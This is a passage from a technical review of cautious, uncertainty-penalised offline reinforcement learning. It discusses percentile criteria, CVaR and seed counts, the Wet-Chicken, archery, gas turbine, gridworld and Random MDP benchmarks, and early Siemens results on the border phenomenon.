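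where G(D) is the return that the method promises for data set D. The true MDP is now fixed and the probability is over data sets. This is the frequentist version of the percentile criterion, and a method can satisfy one version and violate the other.

In a small example, an action has an unknown success rate, and the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two tries, the planner uses the 10% quantile of the posterior as a lower bound on the success rate, so the bound has a 10% posterior probability of being too high. The bound is 0.03 after no successes, 0.20 after one and 0.46 after two. If the true rate is 0.15, the bound is too high whenever at least one try succeeds, which happens in 1 − 0.85² = 28% of data sets.

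| True success rate | Data sets in which the promise is too high |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28% |
| 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0% |
| Average over all rates from 0 to 1 | 10% |

Experimenters testing the same correct calculation would conclude that the method is perfectly safe if they happened to build a simulator with a rate of 0.60, and that it fails almost three times as often as it should if they chose 0.15.

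The last row shows that the two versions agree if the true MDPs come from the prior. In that case, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability for every data set also holds in 90% of cases overall. An experiment can meet this condition by drawing a new true MDP from the prior for each data set. In practice, the prior would have to resemble the range of plants on which engineers will use the method.

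The two versions also agree when there is plenty of data. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose spread matches the sampling error of the estimate. With 1,000 tries in the example, the promise would be too high in close to 10% of data sets for any true rate that is not very near 0 or 1. Lobo and colleagues' version of this result requires that the data cover every action in every state more and more often as the data set grows, and that the influence of the prior fade away. Two tries of a rare action are far from meeting these conditions, and rare actions are the reason for using these methods.

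Another option is to derive a guarantee that holds for every possible true MDP, without any prior. Behzadian and colleagues also do this, but the guarantee is much weaker. In a test with a pole balancing on a cart, their best guarantee with a prior was 12% below the return that the average model predicts for its best policy, compared with 69% below without a prior.

If promised scores are usually high and rarely overstated, test scores will usually be high too. Suppose the promised score is too high in at most 5% of data sets and below 6.0 in another 5%. Then at most 10% of the policies can score below 6.0. But good test scores don't imply accurate promised scores, since a method may produce good policies from nearly every data set even when its promised scores are far too high or far too low. A strong result over redrawn data is therefore evidence about how the method usually performs on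 that problem. Someone who has only one data set and wants to know what to expect from it still needs a posterior and a sensible prior.

### Averages, quantiles and tails

Once a researcher has scores from many data sets, she has to summarise them. The common measures are:

- The **mean** is the sum of the scores divided by their number.
- The **q-quantile** is the highest level that at least a share 1 − q of the policies reach. The 0.1-quantile is a level that 90% of them reach.
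- **CVaR** at q, or conditional value at risk, is the mean score of the worst share q of the policies.
- The **probability of falling below the behaviour policy** is the share of policies that score less than the policy that collected the data.
- The **worst case** is the lowest score.

The following invented scores show how much the choice matters. Two methods each produce ten policies from ten data sets:

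- Method A: 7.0, 7.0, 7.0, 6.8, 6.8, 6.8, 6.6, 6.6, 5.4, 4.0
- Method B: 6.5, 6.5, 6.4, 6.4, 6.3, 6.3, 6.2, 6.2, 6.1, 6.1

| Measure | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | 6.3 | A |
| 0.2-quantile | 6.6 | 6.2 | A |
| 0.1-quantile | 5.4 | 6.1 | B |
| 20% CVaR | 4.7 | 6.1 | B |
| Worst case | 4.0 | 6.1 | B |
| Share below a behaviour policy that scores 6.0 | 20% | 0% | B |
| Share below a behaviour policy that scores 6.4 | 20% | 60% | A |

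A is usually better, but two of its policies are poor. The 0.2-quantile is 6.6 however low those two score, because the other eight all score at least 6.6. The 20% CVaR is the average of the two low scores, 4.7. If the worst policy scored 0 instead of 4.0, the CVaR would drop to 2.7, but the 0.2-quantile would still be 6.6.

Either method can look better when compared with the behaviour policy, depending on how well that policy already performs. If the plant already runs at 6.0, B never makes things worse. If it runs at 6.4, B makes things worse in six cases out of ten, though never by more than 0.3, while A does so in only two, by 1.0 and 2.4. A count of failures doesn't measure their size, so a researcher should report it with a measure that does, such as CVaR.

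Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build the comparison into the percentile criterion. They start from the problem of maximising the average return over the posterior, subject to

P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π_b is the behaviour policy and ζ is a small loss that the user tolerates. They have in mind a policy that goes out to many devices at once and that nobody can quickly replace, so that one unlucky data set harms all of the devices together. If each device learned from its own data instead, good and bad policies would partly balance out, and the operator would have more reason to look at the mean.

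Their experiments also test something different from what the method guarantees. The criterion is defined over possible models given one data set, but they redraw the data 100,000 times in fixed environments and report the mean and the 1% CVaR. On a small grid, a method that penalises rarely tried actions had one of the best means, but with small data sets its worst policies did worse than the behaviour policy, which the mean alone would not have shown.

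The lowest score tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so worst cases are comparable only when the number of runs is equal. A researcher who tries 1,000 data sets will usually find a worse policy than one who tries 10, even with the same method.

### Subtracting the spread of returns

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose one number that combines performance with consistency. They consider a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Another robot with the same average return cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day, and most people would prefer it. To express such a preference, they score a policy by its lower confidence bound,

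LCB(π) = P − ασ

where P is the policy's typical return, σ is the spread of its returns and α is a number that the user sets. At α = 0, with the mean as P, the score is the ordinary average.

The formula resembles Q − ξσ, but its σ instead measures chance variation within episodes, because Flageat and colleagues run one finished policy many times. This σ does not shrink to zero with more data. The weight α affects only the scoring, unlike ξ, which changes the policy.

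The researchers tested policies for two simulated walking robots under several kinds of noise, with 256 runs of each policy and ten training seeds. They compared SAC and TD3, two widely used methods that learn Q-values with neural networks, with evolution strategies (ES), which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. R-ES is a variant that also rewards a small spread. For σ they used the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Half of a policy's returns lie within one MAD of its median. On the four-legged robot, with random starting positions, they obtained:

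| Method | Score at α = 0 (mean return) | MAD | Score at α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |

Each figure is a separate average over seeds, so the columns do not combine exactly. SAC has by far the highest mean return but ranks below both evolution strategies at α = 2,000, even though its MAD is only about 0.02% of its mean. Based on these figures, ES overtakes SAC only when α reaches roughly 1,400, and few people would give up almost 2,000 points of average return to remove a typical deviation of less than 2.

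Under the proposal, the user chooses α and the measures for P and σ. Flageat and colleagues suggest scaling performance and spread to the same range to make α easier to interpret, and they call the choice a matter of preference. The measure of spread can matter as much as α. Suppose A and B above were two policies, each scored over ten runs. If P is the mean and σ is the standard deviation, B overtakes A at α = 0.12. If σ is instead the MAD, which is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, B overtakes A only at α = 1.

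For small numbers of runs, Flageat and colleagues recommend the median as P because outliers hardly affect it. A's score is then 6.8 − 0.2α and B's is 6.3 − 0.1α, so A scores higher for α below 5. Both scores would be the same if A's worst run had scored −100 instead of 4.0, so a measure that resists outliers is a poor choice when the outliers are the failures the user wants to avoid.

### How many runs a claim needs

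If a method fails on 10% of data sets, five runs will all miss the failure 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Rarer failures need many more runs:

| Frequency of failure | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
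| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give an example of this in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on a navigation task in which about 5% of runs go very badly. None of their first ten runs did, so they overestimated the average and underestimated the variation, and four of the confidence intervals they calculated missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to capture the variation, and about 30 to estimate the average accurately.

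A method that never fails in testing may still have a true failure rate above zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a method that succeeded with all 50 of its seeds. The paper gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the method's true success rate, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

In the example, ten runs are weak evidence of a difference between A and B. If the data sets are independent, the difference of 0.1 between the means has a standard error of 0.31. B had no failures, but a method that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of having none in ten runs.

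Quantiles and CVaR depend mainly on the worst runs, so estimating them takes more runs than estimating the mean. With 100 runs, an average of 10 scores fall below the true 0.1-quantile, with a standard deviation of 3, so the true quantile lies roughly between the 4th and 16th worst scores. With 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that no score falls below it. A 1% CVaR estimated from 10,000 runs averages the worst 100 scores, while an estimate from 100 runs uses only the single worst score. If scores are normally distributed, estimating a 10% CVaR as precisely as the mean takes nearly four times as many runs, and a 1% CVaR takes about 21 times as many. Rare catastrophes increase the number of runs required further.

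In a small MDP, a researcher can calculate each policy's expected return exactly and repeat the experiment thousands of times. In larger problems, the expected return has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes, which makes the worst results look worse than they are. Suppose every policy has a true performance of 6.0 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The worst 10% of the estimates will average about 5.1, even though all the policies perform equally well. Laroche and colleagues saw this effect in a helicopter simulation, where the behaviour policy's 10% CVaR was below its mean even though the policy never changed. Evaluating each policy over more episodes reduces this error. With 100 times as many episodes, the average in this example would rise to about 5.9.

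### Seeds and intervals in practice

Many experiments with neural networks use only three to ten runs. The usual 95% interval for a mean is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier that depends on n. Patterson and colleagues give its value as 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for a thousand. The formula assumes that scores are roughly normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote", warns that scores are often skewed and recommends bootstrap intervals in that case. To compute one, a researcher draws n scores at random from the n that she has, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. She does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. Patterson and colleagues also prefer this method as a default. But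 no amount of resampling can produce a failure that none of the original runs contained.

Patterson and colleagues distinguish a confidence interval around the mean from a tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of the individual runs, such as 90%. With more runs, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, while the tolerance interval approaches the actual spread of the runs. A method can therefore have a very narrow confidence interval and still often produce bad policies, so the tolerance interval is more informative about robustness.

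Another common summary is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021 after finding that comparisons based on five runs per task, on a set of Atari games, could show an improvement more than half the time when there was none. It is useful for comparing typical performance, especially across many games of very different difficulty, but it discards the lowest scores, which show how badly a method can fail. Leaving out two scores at each end raises A's figure to 6.8, while B's stays at 6.3. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection, and report rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried.

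How many runs are enough depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two means at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is now the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning post-training, reports a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 takes 44 and a gain of 2 about 99. Yes-or-no outcomes take more. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of networks with and without memory, detecting a difference of 10 points in how often the network learned the task would have taken 93 seeds, and a difference of 5 points 369. Claims about how often a policy falls below the behaviour policy are of this yes-or-no type.

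*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, checks how the number of seeds affects its estimates, using 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to tell which method was best. Beyond five, each further seed narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks, and the main results use ten. This guidance applies to estimating a mean, but a failure that occurs in 10% of runs still has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of ten seeds.

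Researchers can use fewer runs if they give both methods the same data sets and analyse the difference in scores on each one. If a data set that is bad for one method is usually bad for the other, much of the variation cancels out. When the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8, comparing their means takes a fifth as many runs as it would with separate data sets.

Researchers also have to choose ξ without biasing the comparison in favor of the cautious method. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good values of ξ, scores each on separate runs and reports the best. The reported mean will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, for the same reason that the action with the highest estimated value is often overestimated. The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing ξ on some data sets and reporting the result on new ones.

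More runs on one problem reduce the uncertainty about that problem only. *Memory or a Clock?* tested programs on navigating maps they had not seen in training. With 64 test maps, the choice of maps alone created more uncertainty about one network's success rate than the 5-point margin the analysis aimed for, so adding seeds could not have achieved that margin. Likewise, 100,000 data sets from a single MDP can show very precisely how a method performs on that MDP, but a claim about industrial plants in general needs many different MDPs.

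## The test environments and how their data are collected

Most of the evidence from small problems comes from five environments: a river, an archery target, a gas turbine, a gridworld and a generator of random MDPs. Each test combines an environment with a way of collecting data in it. Both affect the result, and caution can look useful or useless in the same environment depending on how the data are collected.

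### Wet-Chicken

In Wet-Chicken, which Volker Tresp introduced in 1994, a canoeist tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. In the one-dimensional version, the position x runs from 0 at the start to l at the waterfall, and the reward at each step is x. The canoeist can drift, hold or paddle back, which changes x by 0, −1 or −2. The current then adds 1, and turbulence adds a uniformly random number between −2.5 and 2.5. A canoeist who goes over the waterfall starts again at x = 0.

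Hans and Udluft made the river two-dimensional in 2009. The position y runs across a river of width w, and two further actions move the canoe one cell to the left or right. The flow v and the turbulence s depend on y:

v = 3y/w  and  s = 3.5 − v

The left side is slow but turbulent, and the right side is calm but too fast to paddle back against. If a is the effect of the action and τ is a random number between −1 and 1, the new position is x + a + v + τs, rounded to a whole number. For the boundaries, Scholl and colleagues give rules that complete the description. A canoe that turbulence pushes back past the start ends up at x = 0, and one that tries to leave through a bank stays in the outermost column. Going over the waterfall returns it to (0, 0). A canoeist who moves sideways also drifts with the current. (Their printed equations contain two slips: the sideways update uses x instead of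 y, and one boundary condition has its inequality reversed.)

Hans and Udluft round "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest integer or the next one up. Scholl and colleagues round to the nearest, and so do the calculations here. This reading fits Hans and Udluft's remark that the right edge has no turbulence. At y = w, the flow is 3 and the turbulence is 0.5, which is too little to change the rounded result. But in a river with columns numbered 0 to 9, the last column is y = 9, where turbulence still has some effect.

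Suppose the canoeist is on the 10×10 river at x = 8 and y = 5, and holds. The flow is 1.5 and the turbulence 2.0, so the position before turbulence is 8 − 1 + 1.5 = 8.5. Turbulence spreads it evenly between 6.5 and 10.5. Anything from 9.5 upwards rounds to 10 or more, which is over the waterfall, so the chance of going over is

(10.5 − 9.5) / 4 = 25%.

The canoe otherwise ends up at 7, 8 or 9, with a chance of 25% each. If positions were always rounded up, the chance of going over would be 37.5%. The same calculation gives the risk for the other actions and positions at y = 5:

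| Position | Drift, left or right | Hold | Paddle back |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| x = 7 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| x = 8 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| x = 9 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The average next position after holding at x = 8 is 6, counting a fall as 0. Paddling back gives 7.5 with no immediate risk. But if the data contain only three holds there, the chance that none ended in a fall is 0.75³, or 42%. If none did, the estimated risk is zero and the estimated next position is about 8, so holding looks better than paddling back.

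Hans and Udluft collected data with random actions on rivers of 10×10 and 20×20 cells. Their data sets ranged from about 1,000 to 100,000 transitions on the smaller river and from about 1,000 to a million on the larger one. They used a discount factor of 0.95 and scored each policy over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Random actions reduce x by 0.6 per step on average, and on the 10×10 river the current is stronger than that only beyond y = 2, so a canoeist who starts at (0, 0) spends much of the time near the start.

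Scholl and colleagues used a 5×5 river and a behaviour policy that steers the canoe to the middle cell, (2, 2), and paddles back once there. In 10% of steps it instead picks one of the five actions at random, so each action other than its usual one for that cell has a 2% chance. They calculated exact expected discounted returns of 29.8 for this policy, 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the best policy. Paddling back from (2, 2) cannot take the canoe over the waterfall, so the data contain few falls.

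### Archery

The archery problem of Schneegass and colleagues has 25 aiming points in a 5×5 grid. The archer can move the aim one point in any of four directions or shoot, and a hit earns a reward of 1. The chance of a hit is 0.50 in the centre and falls by 0.11 with each step away from it, to 0.06 in the corners. The data come from random episodes that start in the centre and last 25 actions.

Scores depend on the version of the problem. In the deterministic version, moves always succeed and the best policy averages 0.5 hits per step. In the 2008 stochastic version, there is a 25% chance of "choosing another action", and the best policy averages 0.31. That average matches a rule that replaces the chosen action with a random one of the five 25% of the time, even when the archer chooses to shoot. Hans instead describes a 25% chance of moving in the wrong direction, and some of his policies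 average more than 0.45, so scores from the two stochastic versions are not comparable.

Sixteen of the 25 points lie on the edge of the target, where random episodes from the centre seldom go. If the data contained one shot from each edge point, there would be a 95% chance that at least one point had an estimated hit rate of 100%. With five shots from each, the chance that at least one had an estimated rate above the centre's 50% would be 60%, and with 20 shots from each it would be 4%. Collecting more data can therefore make the standard approach worse at first, because it adds the first few shots from the edge.

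### Gas turbine control

Schneegass and colleagues also tested their method on gas turbine control, where the state is continuous. Earlier work had reduced the state to four variables that together contain approximately all the relevant information about the past. The researchers divided each variable into four, five or six intervals, which gives 4⁴ = 256, 5⁴ = 625 or 6⁴ = 1,296 cells, and treated each cell as a state. They ran 50 trials with short random episodes that started from different operating points.

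Each data set had 10,000 observations regardless of the number of cells, which averages 39 per cell on the coarse grid and 8 on the fine one, before dividing them among the actions. A finer grid therefore leaves more estimation uncertainty. A coarse grid treats different turbine states as the same, so the differences within a cell look like randomness in the environment, and more data will not remove them.

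The turbine is the hardest of the five environments to rebuild. The 2008 paper refers to an earlier publication for the details of the control problem, and the best achievable score is unknown.

### Gridworld and Random MDPs

Laroche and colleagues used a 5×5 gridworld in which the program starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Each move up, down, left or right goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy is worth 0.6 and the behaviour policy 0.4. Data sets contain between 10 and 10,000 complete trajectories.

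Their other benchmark, Random MDPs, creates a new problem for every run. Each has 50 states and four actions, and each action in each state can lead to four next states. The discount factor and the reward for reaching the goal are the same as in the gridworld. The generator places the goal at the state hardest to reach from the start. The best policy is again worth about 0.6, which corresponds to reaching the goal in roughly ten steps. An appendix to the paper lists 25 states, but the main text gives 50, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) confirm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*.

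The experimenter also sets the quality of the behaviour policy with a number η between 0.1 and 0.9:

ρ(π_b) = η ρ(π*) + (1 − η) ρ(π_u)

Here π* is the best policy and π_u chooses all actions with equal probability. To build π_b, the generator uses the Q-values of π* to compute a softened version of it that gives better actions higher probabilities. It adjusts the softening until performance is halfway between the target and the optimum. It then repeatedly picks a random state and moves 0.1 of probability from the best action to another, until performance falls to the target.

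This procedure bases the behaviour policy on information that a real operator would not have. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore turn another randomly chosen state into a second goal before collecting the data, as do Scholl and colleagues. The second goal is easier to reach than the original, but the behaviour policy was not designed to reach it.

Because the problems differ between runs, the researchers report a normalised score, which is 0 for the behaviour policy and 1 for the best policy. This scale can magnify small losses. Suppose the best policy is worth 0.60 and random actions 0.20. With η = 0.9, the behaviour policy is worth 0.56. A new policy worth 0.54 then scores −0.5, although it is worth only 0.02 less than the behaviour policy. With η = 0.1, the behaviour policy is worth 0.24, and the same new policy scores 0.83.

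### How data collection affects the result

A cautious policy tends to stay where the data are dense. Whether this helps depends on whether the rewards there are good.

| Environment | Data collection | Where data are dense | Where rewards are highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | Random actions from the centre | Near the centre | At the centre |
| Wet-Chicken, 10×10 and 20×20 | Random actions from the start | Near the start | Near the waterfall |
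| Wet-Chicken, 5×5 | Mostly steering for (2, 2) | Around (2, 2) | Near the waterfall |
| Gridworld | Behaviour policy worth 0.4 | In the middle of the grid | At the top right corner |
| Random MDPs | Behaviour policy of quality η | On that policy's usual routes | At the goals |

Archery is the most favourable case for caution because the best aiming point is also the one with the least uncertainty. Caution corrects for lucky hits at the edge and does little harm elsewhere. If the episodes started in a corner instead, the least uncertain point would have a hit rate of 0.06, and strong caution could keep the archer aiming there.

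The river with random exploration lies in between. Some caution helps, because the canoeist will sometimes have survived near the waterfall by luck while the data were being collected. Too much caution keeps the canoe near the start, where data are plentiful but the reward is low. Hans and Udluft saw this with small data sets and high values of ξ, and suggested that better exploration could help. Laroche and colleagues found a more extreme case in the gridworld, where a planner that optimised against the worst plausible model stayed in the middle of the grid, where the reward was predictably zero, instead of heading for the goal.

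They also tested the effect of data collection directly, by replacing the behaviour policy's data with data from random actions in the same gridworld. With the original data, the standard approach sometimes produced terrible policies even from large data sets, because the behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. With random data, the standard approach no longer got worse as the data grew, and it became safe at 100 trajectories. A method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions no longer improved on the standard approach. Methods that copy the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce still did clearly better than the standard approach, so covering the actions more evenly removed much of the benefit of caution but not all of it.

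The quality of the behaviour policy matters for a similar reason. At η = 0.1, the policy acts almost at random, so it tries every action fairly often and is easy to beat. The standard approach was among the best methods here, both on safety and on average performance. At η = 0.9, little is known about the alternatives to the policy's usual actions, and there is little room for improvement. In this setting, the worst 1% of policies from the standard approach performed worse than the behaviour policy. A researcher's conclusion about caution could therefore depend on which setting they reported.

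Methods that calculate variances instead of just counting visits have an advantage when some actions have more random outcomes than others. In the middle of the 10×10 river, holding at y = 0 can move the canoe to any of seven cells with equal probability, while holding at y = 9 has only two possible outcomes. After ten tries of each, the average movement has a standard error of 0.63 cells at y = 0 and 0.15 at y = 9. A penalty based on visit counts would be the same for both actions, but uncertainty propagation can account for the difference. In Random MDPs, every action has four possible outcomes, so visit counts already indicate uncertainty fairly well and calculating variances adds less.

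A test would hide any benefit of caution if the planner had abundant data for every action or knew that the environment was deterministic, because little estimation uncertainty would remain. Caution does harm when the best option is a poorly known one. This can happen in Random MDPs, where a program that sticks to familiar routes may miss the second goal, but the archery target has nothing comparable.

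### What small, fully known problems leave out

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, designed a new environment in response to the gap between common test problems and industrial control. Udluft was a co-author, so the concern about this gap came partly from the group that had used Wet-Chicken and archery.

One difference is the number of variables. With five intervals per variable, 64% of the cells in a two-dimensional grid lie on the edge, compared with 87% in four dimensions and over 99% in ten. If data are sparse at the edges, results from a 5×5 grid may understate how much of a real plant's state space is poorly known. A table of counts for ten variables would also have almost 10 million cells, too many to fill in. A method then has to generalise between similar states, which introduces errors that a small table does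 not have.

In the river, grid and archery problems, the program also sees the complete state, and the dynamics never change. A turbine's sensors may miss something important, and Hans notes that wear changes how a plant behaves. A bad action can also damage a turbine, whereas a canoeist who goes over the waterfall loses some reward and has to travel down the river again.

Researchers who know the environment can choose the caution weight, ξ, by testing many values. Scholl and colleagues did this for DUIPI and settled on ξ = 0.5 for the river and ξ = 0.1 for Random MDPs. An engineer with one data set and no reliable simulator cannot run that search, and would have to choose ξ without knowing which of the two problems their plant is more like.

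## What the first comparisons found

The first evidence that caution makes policies more robust comes from three publications by the Siemens group. In 2008, Schneegass and colleagues tested the full-matrix method on archery and gas turbine control. In 2009, Hans and Udluft tested DUIPI and the full-matrix method on Wet-Chicken and reported a gain in robustness. In his 2014 thesis, Hans repeated the archery test with many more trials and tested whether uncertainty estimates help in choosing between finished policies. Every comparison uses the standard approach, ξ = 0, as its baseline.

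### Archery

Schneegass and colleagues ran 50 trials for each data size and reported the average number of hits per step. The best possible average is 0.31 in the stochastic version and 0.50 in the deterministic one. Bold figures mark the highest score in each row.

| Version | Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 4 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 100 | 0.14 | **0.16** | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
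| Stochastic | 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Stochastic | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | **0.29** | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic | 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | **0.31** | **0.31** | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Deterministic | 100 | 0.35 | **0.38** | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Deterministic | 500 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.41** | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Deterministic | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | **0.45** | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
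| Deterministic | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.48 |

With 500 observations in the stochastic version, a caution weight of 1 raised the score from 0.17 to 0.25, and a weight of 5 cut it to 0.04. With 100 observations, a weight of 2 was enough to cut the score from 0.14 to 0.05. An archer who chose randomly among the five actions at every step would average about 0.05, so the most cautious policies were no better than random ones.

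The table has no standard deviations, but the range of possible scores limits how large the standard errors can be. Scores between 0 and 0.31 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.16, so the difference between two averages of 50 trials has a standard error of at most about 0.03. The gain of 0.08 with 500 observations is about two and a half times that maximum. The gain from 0.14 to 0.16 with 100 observations could easily be due to chance.

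All these figures are means, which usually reveal little about the worst policies unless they are close to the maximum. With 2,500 observations in the stochastic version, the policies at ξ = 1 averaged 0.31, the same as the optimum to two decimals. Allowing for rounding, the average shortfall is at most 0.01, so at most three of the 50 policies scored below 0.15. With 500 observations, the average was 0.25, which could occur even if 21 of the 50 scored below 0.15.

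### Why the best ξ rises with the amount of data

In the deterministic version, the best caution weight was 0.5 with 100 observations, 2 with 500 or 1,000, and 3 to 4 with 2,500. Schneegass and colleagues attribute the increase to uncertainty falling with more observations.

A shot from the centre hits half the time. If the data contain n such shots, the estimated hit rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√(n − 1). Moving the aim earns nothing, and in the deterministic version there is no doubt about that. Ignoring later rewards, the cautious archer therefore shoots from the centre only if

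0.5 − ξ × 0.5/√(n − 1) > 0,  that is, ξ < √(n − 1).

If a move that would take the aim off the target leaves it unchanged, random episodes provide about 2 shots from the centre in 100 observations, 10 in 500, 20 in 1,000 and 50 in 2,500. The limits on ξ are then 1.0, 3.0, 4.4 and 7.0. The scores in the table drop sharply at roughly these limits, between ξ = 0.5 and 1 with 100 observations, between 2 and 3 with 500, and between 3 and 4 with 1,000. With 2,500 observations, no value of ξ in the table is large enough to cause a sharp drop.

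The same ξ therefore has a much stronger effect on a small data set than on a large one. An engineer who finds that ξ = 2 works well with 1,000 observations can't assume it is safe with 100. This is awkward because estimation uncertainty is greatest in small data sets, and caution ought to be most useful there.

### The border phenomenon

Methods that maximise a low quantile normally give up some average performance in return for fewer very bad results. In archery, moderate caution raised the average too. Schneegass and colleagues attribute this to what they call the border phenomenon, in which the standard approach favours little-explored states that gave a high reward by luck. A cautious policy avoids many of these mistakes, and replacing those low scores with higher ones improves the mean as well as the worst results.

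Hans and Udluft describe the condition more generally, as states that the data rarely cover but that can bring a high reward. These states need not lie at a border. In the river task, they are the cells near the waterfall.

A gain in the average also means that the estimates were poor. If the prior matched the range of problems that a program will meet, and the program maximised the exact average return over the posterior, no other policy could do better on average over those problems, so subtracting ξσ could not raise the average. It did so in archery because plain counting ignores the fact, known to any archer, that aiming far from the centre usually goes badly. The penalty on uncertainty partly made up for this omission. A better prior could also do so. The 16 edge points have an average hit rate of 0.17, so a planner who gave this knowledge the weight of ten shots would start each edge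 point with 1.7 hits and 8.3 misses. One lucky hit in one shot would raise the estimate to 2.7/11, or about 0.25, and the planner would still prefer the centre without a penalty on uncertainty.

The border phenomenon can also make the standard approach perform worse with more data. In the deterministic version, the standard approach's average fell from 0.35 with 100 observations to 0.32 with 500, then returned to 0.35 with 1,000. That dip is within the sampling error of 50 trials, but Hans found the same pattern over 1,000 trials. With fewer than 100 observations, his standard policies did only slightly worse than the cautious ones. Their average then levelled off and fell, and recovered only with much larger data sets. The policies at ξ = 1 and ξ = 2 did not level off and fall in this way.

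Hans also attributes this to lucky hits from the edge. Judging by the number of shots per point, these hits do the most harm at around 500 observations. On the same assumption about moves off the target, 100 observations contain about two shots from the centre and fewer than one from each edge point. Lucky records then occur all over the target, including near the centre, where following them does little harm. With 500 observations, there are about ten shots from the centre and three from each edge point. The centre's hit rate has begun to settle near its true value of 50%, but there is a 78% chance that at least one edge point has hit with two or more of its three shots. With 2,500 observations, each edge point has about 16 shots, and few edge points still look better than the centre.

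### Gas turbine control

For the turbine, Schneegass and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities on each of the three grids, either by plain counting or with a flat prior (α = 1). The table gives the average over 50 trials at ξ = 0 and at the best of the seven values of ξ they tried. It also gives results for three other learning methods that used the same grids and ten times as much data.

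| Method | Observations | 256 cells | 625 cells | 1,296 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting, ξ = 0 | 10,000 | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| Plain counting, best ξ | 10,000 | 0.855 (ξ = 5) | 0.833 (ξ = 3) | 0.840 (ξ = 4) |
| Flat prior, ξ = 0 | 10,000 | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| Flat prior, best ξ | 10,000 | 0.854 (ξ = 4 or 5) | 0.787 (ξ = 3) | 0.800 (ξ = 2 or 3) |
| Q-learning | 100,000 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
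| Prioritised sweeping | 100,000 | 0.657 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| Fuzzy reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 0.662 | 0.657 | 0.668 |

Caution helped on every grid and with both estimators. On the coarse grid with plain counting, the score rose with each increase in ξ up to 5, the largest value tried, so the best value may be higher. In archery, ξ = 5 performed very badly with fewer than 2,500 observations.

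The three other grid methods all scored lower than the cautious policies, but this is weak evidence for caution because much of the difference was already present at ξ = 0. The standard approach with plain counting beat all three on every grid, using a tenth of the data. The gain from caution itself is the difference between the first two rows: 0.119 on the coarse grid, 0.082 on the medium grid and 0.073 on the fine grid.

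Three controllers that used neural networks scored 0.851, 0.859 and 0.861, also from 100,000 observations. The best cautious policy nearly matched them with 10,000. This is a promising result for a method meant for scarce data, but the comparison doesn't include networks trained on 10,000 observations. The researchers also picked the best ξ from the same results they compared with the networks, which slightly favours the cautious method.

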